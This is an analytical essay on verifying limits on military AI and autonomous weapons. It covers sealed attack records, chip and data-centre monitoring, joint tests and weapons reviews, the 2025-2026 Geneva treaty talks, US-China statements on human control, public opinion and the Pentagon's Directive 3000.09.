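Suppose a drone hits an ambulance, and the drone's owner says a pilot mistook the ambulance for an army lorry. If anyone has edited the pilot's video since the attack, even by a single bit, its code won't match the one recorded at the time. The system would also expose an army that couldn't produce a record, or whose weapon fired before the order was given.

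A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since the box sealed it. An army could let software choose the targets and have a soldier approve every one, and the sealed record would show a person giving the order. The record would still be useful because it would reveal how long the soldier looked at the target, which outsiders can only guess at for Gaza and Iran. An army could also keep a second fleet of drones without boxes. To catch this, inspectors would have to learn of an attack some other way, work out who carried it out and find that no hash existed for it.

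The war in Ukraine poses a problem for the 2013 design, which was meant mainly for drones that fire a missile or a gun and survive. A drone that explodes on impact usually destroys its box, and if jamming has cut the link, the code never reaches the drone. The console would still have its half of the evidence, but inspectors would struggle to match it to a particular wreck.

Storage would probably not be a serious obstacle for short flights. A hash and a timestamp take about 40 bytes, so a million attacks would need 40 megabytes. If each full record were 30 megabytes of video, the army would have to keep about 30 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Harack and colleagues are more worried about weapons that operate alone for months and would have to store everything on board.

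Gubrud and Altmann expected a leak of the inspectors' files to reveal only meaningless codes. That seems a little optimistic, because each code comes with a time, and the times would show when and how often an army attacked. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the codes in daily or weekly bundles. An army could hash its records in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code represented the whole day. Later it could prove that any single record had been in the bundle, using only about 20 extra codes if the bundle held a million records. However, the army would have until the end of the day to forge a record, so longer gaps protect more secrets but allow more cheating.

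Inspectors could also check sealed records at random. If one attack in a hundred broke the rule, they would need to check 299 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. They would have to choose the records after the army had sealed them, because otherwise the army could make sure that the chosen records showed no violations. Few armies would show 299 combat videos to foreigners during a war, but some might do so years later. Harack and colleagues think that even inspections delayed that long might deter some abuse, though rivals would trust the arrangement less.

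This kind of record-keeping doesn't need a scientific breakthrough, but Harack and colleagues were still describing it as a proposal in 2025. Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch, and Gubrud acknowledged in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that it had attracted little recognition. A government could test the idea on its own drones without a treaty, which would at least show whether the recording boxes survive ordinary use.

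### Monitoring chips and data centres

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which are easier to find and inspect than software. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

In one version, inspectors from both sides would examine a data centre and then monitor it so that nobody could secretly change the equipment. Devices on its network would record a hash of the data going in and out. The owner would later take the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the two sides had built together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes and run tests on it, some of them secret. The rival would learn whether the owner had obeyed the rules but would never see the model. This comes close to Coe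 and Vaynman's theoretical ideal of an inspection that reveals only whether a state is complying.

Some of the technology needed to check compliance already exists. Several leading AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets a computer process data that its operators can't read and prove which program it ran. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might need only several months to design and install the network devices needed for verification, whereas new features on the chips would take years to reach most data centres. Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre for these checks or tested the whole system against a state determined to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) concluded that research must progress significantly before states could rely on such verification.

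The simplest way to cheat would be to use chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for monitoring chips and argues that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. New chips are fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones and three firms supply the special memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it was looking for large sites and using public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner.

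Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 top-end chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A million such chips would fill a hundred sites of that size, and slightly smaller sites could look like ordinary warehouses. Spies and whistleblowers would find some of these sites, and a government has better sources than Epoch AI.

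Fujimoto and Benz want to apply this kind of monitoring only to military systems, which would avoid burdening civilian research. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally, and they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. It may be true of large models that advise commanders, but it is less likely to be true of targeting software. A small model can recognise a lorry, and in Shaya's radar experiments a larger model was no less dependent on the background than a smaller one.

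A military-only rule also requires a way to tell which computing is military. Monitors who watched only military data centres would have missed the training of Claude, the general-purpose model used in Maven. An army could also use very little computing power to adapt an open-weight model. Chip monitoring might help to enforce a limit on the most powerful models, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a drone needs human approval before it attacks.

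### Joint tests and weapons reviews

Two states could also test a system together. This would somewhat resemble the benchmark readings of 1989, which American inspectors took and Soviet escorts confirmed. States and researchers can also rehearse an inspection before any treaty exists. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a trial based on an imaginary agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites. The organisers wrote a protocol, adapted procedures from New START and an older treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and used radiation measurements to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

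Friendly states could run a similar rehearsal for AI by inspecting one another's drones, with each trying to hide an autonomous mode in its own. It would be cheap, and a failure would be as informative as a success. The closest existing practice is probably AISI's testing of American companies' models, which is voluntary for the companies and involves two allies.

Joint tests would be best at catching unreliable systems. If each side brought secret images of places the developers had never seen, the tests might expose the kind of collapse in performance that Shaya found when landscapes changed. But an army could hide its capabilities by submitting a model designed to perform badly, or install a different model after the test. It would also be reluctant to show a rival its system's failures, because the rival could use the images that fooled the system to design camouflage.

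States could instead compare how they review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that such reviews need a lot of money and technical skill, so states have a strong incentive to share methods. Exchanging procedures reveals few secrets and would help small armies that buy drones they couldn't test alone.

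Publishing weapons review procedures would catch very little cheating, because a state can publish a procedure and ignore it. The procedures also need to change. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that reviewers have traditionally examined hardware and software whose behaviour stayed fixed once the weapon was in service. If an army updates its drones every week, its reviewers have to decide which updates count as a new weapon. It would be useful for states to agree on which ones do, even if none of them could check whether the others followed the agreement.

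### Investigating after an attack

Inspectors might do better to examine what a weapon did than what it could do. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes checking after a weapon has been used, with methods investigators already use to examine drones. A wreck may contain a targeting computer, a radio, a spool of fibre-optic cable or stored data. Witnesses and video can show the drone's route, and records of jamming could show whether a pilot could have been in contact with it.

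If a drone with no cable follows and hits a moving car where jamming has cut every radio link, that is strong evidence that software steered the final approach, but a pilot might still have marked the car earlier. To show that the software chose the car, investigators would probably need the drone's memory, a defector or a sealed record from the console. An army could programme its drones to erase their memory, or it could just refuse to answer questions.

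Independent investigators have a respectable record with other weapons. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaigners run, became what Gubrud and Altmann call the de facto verification mechanism for the landmine treaty. But its researchers can recognise a landmine by sight, and the Minab strike was harder for outsiders to explain. Fragments and satellite images helped them establish what had hit the school, but most of what they know about Maven's part comes from leaks by American officials.

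An investigation can't undo an attack, but the prospect of one may discourage the next if the penalty is large enough.

### Measures that need no verification

States can make war less likely without verifying everything. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were meant to reduce danger through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

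An incident hotline is the simplest measure. If a drone malfunctions and crosses a border, the government that owns it can call its neighbour before anyone retaliates. Neither government has to let the other inspect its software, and both usually want to avoid an accidental war. A hotline between the United States and China, for example, could work even if they had not agreed on any limits on military AI.

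Chris Meserole, an AI policy researcher whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, warned that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm a crisis after a military AI accident that looked like aggression. The government responsible would struggle to convince others that it was an accident. A government can explain that a pilot got lost, but it may not know why its software attacked, and it can't promise that the software won't do it again. Sealed records could help even without a treaty, since a state could choose to open one to show that an attack was a mistake.

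States can also announce exercises in advance. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. A modern version could cover large drone launches, so that a neighbour who saw hundreds take off would have been expecting them. The neighbour could check the notice just by watching. But an attacker can use an exercise as cover, as Russia did when it described part of its build-up around Ukraine in early 2022 as training, so a notice isn't a reason to lower one's guard completely.

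Finally, a state can restrain itself and let others see it. Patell and Guest, writing about an American lead in very powerful AI, explain that private assurances achieve little because they are "cheap talk", which an aggressive government could offer as easily as a peaceful one. Spending money on a gesture isn't necessarily better, because an aggressor that expects to gain enough from being trusted will pay for the gesture too. A public promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt the state later. A state with somewhat better drones still needs allies, suppliers and trade, so it has more reason to keep such a promise than the overwhelmingly powerful country Patell and Guest had in mind.

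An army could, for instance, publicly commit to limiting autonomous attacks to warships at sea and having pilots steer its drones on land through fibre-optic cables. Its rivals already collect wrecked drones, so they could count how many had cables. A drone with a cable could still have targeting software, but an army that had secretly switched to autonomy would have little reason to keep carrying the extra weight. A sharp fall in the share of wrecks with cables would warn its rivals without any inspectors, though it might only mean that the army had switched to better radios.

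## What states have agreed and refused: treaty talks, declarations and leaders' statements

Governments seldom announce limits on their own weapons unprompted, so the best guide to the limits they would accept is how they react to a draft. Diplomats have argued over drafts on autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, and twice in 2026 the talks ran into the early hours of a Saturday. A government that planned to ignore a sentence would have little reason to argue late into the night to remove it, so the deleted words are fairly good evidence of what armies don't want to be held to. But delegations also object to words because their lawyers find them vague, or to have something to trade later.

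### From the first meeting to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014. A formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2019 states agreed on eleven guiding principles, which armies could follow without changing anything they did. The principles affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions about using them.

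Going further was harder because any one party can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries stopped progress towards legally binding measures at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. At the annual meeting in 2023, Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The meeting then gave the expert group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same text as those that wanted voluntary guidelines, without first settling which it would become.

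The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who revised a "rolling text" as positions shifted. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that by September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on that text.

### What the expert group put on paper

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, has a definition, a few prohibitions and a longer list of measures that states should take. Some of the measures need much more from engineers than others:

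| Main rules in the December 2025 text | What they need from engineers |
|---|---|
| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | Predictable behaviour, or an area and time small enough to cap the harm |
| Limits on types of target, area, duration and number of attacks | Very little, since commanders can set most of these limits by order |
| The weapon can't significantly change its own mission, for example by learning as it goes | Software that stays fixed during use |
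| People can switch the weapon off in time, or it disables itself | A radio link or a timer |
| Testing, including realistic simulations, and training for operators | Tests that resemble the battlefield |
| A person assesses the legal obligations, and states investigate incidents | Records of what the weapon did |

The "or" in the fourth row matters on a battlefield where signals are jammed. An army can comply while using a drone that nobody can call back, as long as the drone shuts itself down or destroys itself.

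A weapon meets the definition if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, even if a person set the parameters beforehand. The chair's later reading looks only at capability, so a drone with an autonomous mode counts even when its pilot leaves that mode off. Some ship defences that have been in service for decades, and can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, probably count too. Navies won't give those up, so the rules for all weapons that meet the definition have to be loose enough to allow them.

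Most of the prohibitions restate existing law, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The measures for human control add more, but the text mostly introduces them with "should". It provides for no inspections. The closest provision encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets.

One rule in the December text went beyond the battlefield. States were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch explained why he had deleted it, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the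 deletion but accepted it. The remaining text bars states from using such weapons but not from stockpiling them, much as the 1925 ban on using gas did not cover stocks.

### Four requirements that disappeared

The December text called for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and likely effects. Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft went further, requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Roughly, people should be able to foresee what the weapon will do, it should behave consistently, they should be able to reconstruct how it reached a result, and someone should be able to give the reasons. The ICRC considered this paragraph essential because, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, it turned the old rule against indiscriminate attacks into something an army could apply to software.

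In den Bosch kept the four terms in his revision of 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations thought humanitarian law didn't recognise the terms and states interpreted them differently, so he added explanations of what each meant in this context. The next evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while formally ending on time. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, without any of the four terms.

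According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to design, development and ethics, and covered only humanitarian law instead of all international law. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries had forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

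A respectable argument for dropping the four terms is that states would have been promising something nobody knows how to deliver. Engineers can't yet fully explain why a neural network classified an image as a tank. A careful lawyer could refuse to sign whether "explainable" meant a full explanation, which would have banned nearly all targeting software that uses machine learning, or a rough one, which almost any software could provide.

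That argument is strongest for explainability and weakest for traceability. An army can use existing equipment to record what its weapon detected, what it attacked and when. Predictability and reliability fall in between. They are hard to achieve in all conditions, but the July draft called only for "adequately" predictable and reliable functions, and a commander can get closer to that by using a weapon in a small area for a short time. If vagueness had been the only problem, the group could have kept traceability and dropped the others. The Americans and Russians probably also wanted to avoid limits on what they could do.

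The loss of the four requirements may matter less than it first seems. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting that prepared the Review Conference that the final text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, argues that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon has these four properties. If the coalition is right, the text still implies the four requirements. But a government that wants to buy an opaque system can now deny this, and the negotiating record will support its case.

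In a statement in the UN transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. So at least one of the 128 states that joined the consensus on human control reads it as creating no new obligations.

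### The Red Cross's two extra demands

The ICRC wanted governments to negotiate from the July draft and add two rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This would exclude targets that are military only because of their current use, such as a bus carrying troops. An earlier version of the rolling text contained a similar restriction, but it was later removed.

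The ICRC's main reason for the first rule is that it finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The victims could be civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and killing such soldiers could breach the prohibition on "no quarter", which means refusing to leave survivors. The ICRC also worries that police and border forces would adopt the weapons. Human rights law lets the police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor can't judge whether those conditions are met.

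The military objection to this rule is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets and, in Ukraine, often the most important ones, because Russia has frequently attacked in small groups on foot or on motorcycles. A defender that is short of troops, and whose drones lose contact with their pilots because of jamming, would give up a great deal under the rule. It would have the same reason to leave a treaty as Russia's neighbours had to leave the landmine ban.

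The first rule would also, oddly, let an autonomous drone destroy a tank and kill the crew inside, but not attack the same crew once they had climbed out with their rifles. The ICRC's reasoning explains this, because a tank's legal status stays the same and a person's can change. A soldier or a piloted drone could still attack the crew outside the tank.

An army fighting insurgents could object to the second rule because its enemies own few tanks and move around in pickup trucks. Restricting autonomous weapons to tanks and warships would leave the army with almost no targets for them and give some protection to opponents who borrow civilian vehicles. This is a real drawback, but it arises in the cases where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians, and a person could still attack the truck.

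Neither rule needs a finished technical solution. The first needs no engineering, and the second depends on software that can tell a tank from a tractor. That is hard in unfamiliar terrain but much easier than judging whether a particular truck is carrying soldiers today. Even so, the campaign group Article 36 judged in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the missing ban on weapons aimed at people was unlikely to be settled soon.

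### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the convention. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, the talks would take 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, then offered a compromise of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, which would add five days of talks and extend them by a year.

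Before anyone could discuss either proposal, Russia objected to how observers take part. The European Union has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole segment to stop if any state complained (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected. Two smaller meetings under the convention ended the week before without adopting an agenda. Then, on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News (2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*).

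Much of the work moved into closed meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly favors one, but the sequence of drafts he describes fits what other outlets reported about the result.

| When | What the draft mandate asked for |
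|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a draft protocol, to finish by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
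| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By two in the morning the majority had given up its demand for a treaty. Russia still rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

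The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and then recommend a legal form for it, according to Anews. Because the recommendation also needs consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome both a "significant achievement" and a glass that could be half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

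Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, whereas the United States was looking for wording everyone could accept, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Both accounts may be right, since the United States also opposed a binding mandate and had little need to obstruct while Russia was doing it. Washington proposed spending five years sorting out a mandate.

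At the preparatory meeting in September, however, the United States praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. It particularly wanted to discuss when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The United States would probably sign detailed guidance if it stayed voluntary, but it's less clear that Russia would.

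### Where Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea stood

These five countries make or buy advanced weapons and are on good terms with Washington, so their views would matter a lot if a treaty went ahead without the great powers. Reports of those views conflict. The Guardian's account of the final night says all five, along with Türkiye, resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays an earlier Guardian story, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain didn't join that call.

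France said publicly at the preparatory meeting in September that the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it would work towards any version that could win consensus. That leaves room for an instrument that isn't a treaty. France and Germany had also proposed a political declaration in 2017. Most likely, both wanted negotiations and were flexible about the legal form, so reporters could honestly place them on either side.

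Britain, Japan and South Korea were more cautious. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support", Japan spoke of developing rules that can command consensus, and South Korea stressed bringing in all the major states. None of the three ruled out a treaty in these statements, but a state that will only accept rules everyone accepts in effect gives Russia a veto.

China supports developing new rules, and the Guardian listed it among the states willing to accept a protocol. Its support may be narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having a set of features, including being impossible to switch off and learning beyond what people expect. Few armies want to buy such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

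### Ways around the veto

On 29 October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not vote against the resolution, whatever their doubts.

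The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Campaigners count 130 countries that have backed a legally binding one. The vote total has hardly changed since 2023, when the same committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes. But that resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the United States voted for it. Nearly as many states have now supported a more ambitious resolution, which the United States opposed.

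One of the two ways to proceed without consensus in the expert group is to use Article 8 of the convention, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. Any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in September that supported moving to negotiations, so a majority may already exist. Panama raised this option at the preparatory meeting and pointed to a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentions it.

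Article 8 might not avoid the veto, however. It requires a conference to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus, so opponents could attend and insist on consensus again. The supporters would also have to stay united, because losing six of the 70 would take them below 65.

The other way is to negotiate outside the convention, either through the General Assembly, where a majority can launch negotiations, or through a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine treaty. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare such a "parallel process" the weekend before the Review Conference. Even South Africa, which wanted a clear negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also argued against splitting the work.

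Their concern is reasonable, because a treaty without Russia, the United States or China would not cover many of the weapons that worry people. But keeping every state in the same talks is slow, and by 2028 the talks will have been going on for 14 years. The 2026 text is the most that Russia would accept, and the majority could write a considerably stronger one on its own. A sensible compromise might be to keep the expert group working while the willing states negotiate elsewhere. The great powers could then still discuss definitions without controlling the timetable.

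### Declarations on military AI

The Geneva talks leave out decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks with broader discussions of military AI. Those broader discussions have so far produced only voluntary texts.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers all military uses of AI, including decision-support software. The endorsing states say they should conduct legal reviews of new weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Several of these measures resemble the Pentagon's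 own policy on autonomous weapons, so the United States was partly inviting other countries to adopt its practice. The declaration doesn't provide for inspections or require states to publish what they have done.

The February 2023 draft also asked states to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The final version, in November, left that out. Either some governments wanted the sentence removed even though the text is not binding, or American officials judged that more states would sign without it.

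The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a brief "call to action". In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a longer "blueprint" that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

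Ukraine signed while fighting the war in which autonomy is spreading fastest. It could do so without grounding any drones, because the principles concern responsibility, clear chains of command and sharing information where national security allows. They require little, but an army under pressure might keep to them.

Support from the great powers has shrunk as the texts have become more specific. Both supported the 2023 text, one supported the 2024 text and neither supported the 2026 text. There have been only three summits, so changes of government may explain the decline as much as the wording does. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to tie their own hands while their adversaries remain free. Arms-control theorists start from the same diagnosis. Voluntary principles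 don't change the incentives much, because nobody detects or punishes a breach.

*Transformer*'s "A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons" argues that the debate has become stuck on whether to negotiate a treaty, as though there were no other option. The argument has some merit, because a declaration can cover decision-support systems years before any treaty does, and officers can cite it in arguments with their own ministries. But a declaration is a poor substitute for a treaty when the aim is to restrain a rival.

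### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

The great powers have agreed most readily about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

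The Western pledge is stronger because it also covers the information used to make the decision, which could include a language model's summary of early-warning reports for a president. The Biden-Xi sentence covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because software had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles would not have broken it. That gap is worrying because a model's advice can change a lot with the wording of a question. But the Biden-Xi promise is also easy to keep, since no leader is eager to hand over that choice.

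President Trump's government has continued these contacts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. They also scheduled talks on AI for November. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so he evidently saw no conflict between racing to develop AI and holding talks about it.

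The incident channel can work without verification, but only if both sides answer calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A written agreement would not have forced him to answer. It might have helped if lower-ranking officers had already known each other and could have talked without seeming to make a concession. The working groups could create such contacts if both sides keep the groups going.

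In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions of the agreement, one that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

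The first version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would forbid almost nothing, because leaders already decide whether to launch major operations. Every strike in the first days of the Iran war would satisfy the second version, including the one on the school in Minab, since people had ordered the operation and approved the targets. It could also allow a war that began with a human decision to continue with thousands of autonomous attacks. Bessent didn't mention monitoring or define "major" or "involved".

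That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were reluctant to accept a binding treaty and cited the Trump-Xi conversation as evidence that Washington took human control seriously. An understanding between two leaders can be easier to reach than a treaty among 128 states, and these two lead the countries with the most advanced AI. But this understanding rests on one minister's account, and it is easier to abandon than a treaty because neither government would have to notify anyone if it changed its mind.

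The understanding could still become useful if the two governments published an agreed text and then specified which decisions it covers, such as nuclear launch, strikes on each other's satellites and attacks on each other's command centres. Only senior officials would be allowed to order these, though each government would still have to take the other's restraint partly on trust.

### Whether public opinion can hold governments to a norm

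If governments can't inspect one another, their own citizens might restrain them. In a survey published in October 2026, 94 per cent of respondents in Britain favoured a treaty to "control the use of AI weapons", and support was similarly strong in France and Germany, Løvold reports. The polling company Dynata ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty. An earlier Ipsos survey found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries.

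A sponsor with a cause can choose a question that favours its side, and "control the use of AI weapons" is easy to support, especially when the question doesn't mention a treaty's possible drawbacks. Still, even if a neutral pollster had found 70 per cent support, that would be a large majority. Public support has had a limited effect because few people choose a party over its policy on autonomous weapons. The British government did not join the October call for a negotiating mandate, though the poll came out that same month.

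Public opposition to autonomous weapons may also weaken when people learn the drawbacks of giving them up. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) by giving Americans different information before asking for their views. Opposition fell when he told them that other countries were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops. A government would make the same arguments in a war.

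Even opposition to nuclear weapons looks weaker in survey experiments of this kind. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either bomb an Iranian city or lose about 20,000 soldiers in an invasion. Most approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Still, no American president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A norm can therefore survive even when voters say they would accept breaking it, probably because officials, allies and fear of retaliation also support it.

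Public opinion is therefore more likely to help a government that already wants a limit than to force one on a government that doesn't. A minister who refuses to buy weapons that target people can point to the polls when generals complain. Public opinion can do much less in Russia and China, where critics of the armed forces risk prison. Voters in any country also have to find out that their army has broken a rule before they can object, and Americans were still waiting for the Pentagon's report on Minab nine months after the strike.

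## Human control in national rules and company contracts

Some rules on human control are already binding. A defence ministry can order its officers to follow a procedure without a rival country's permission, and an AI company can require its customers to agree not to use its product in certain ways. The United States has published more of its rules than most countries. In 2026 it began to rewrite them and fought one of its main AI suppliers in court.

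### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the requirement for human judgement concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can meet it by studying an area, judging that an autonomous weapon would be lawful there and launching it, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

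Many people in the Pentagon seem to think the directive requires more than it does. In 2021 a colonel working on counter-drone weapons said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2026 a Pentagon official similarly told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This misreading may make some officers more careful than the directive requires, but the public shouldn't rely on it.

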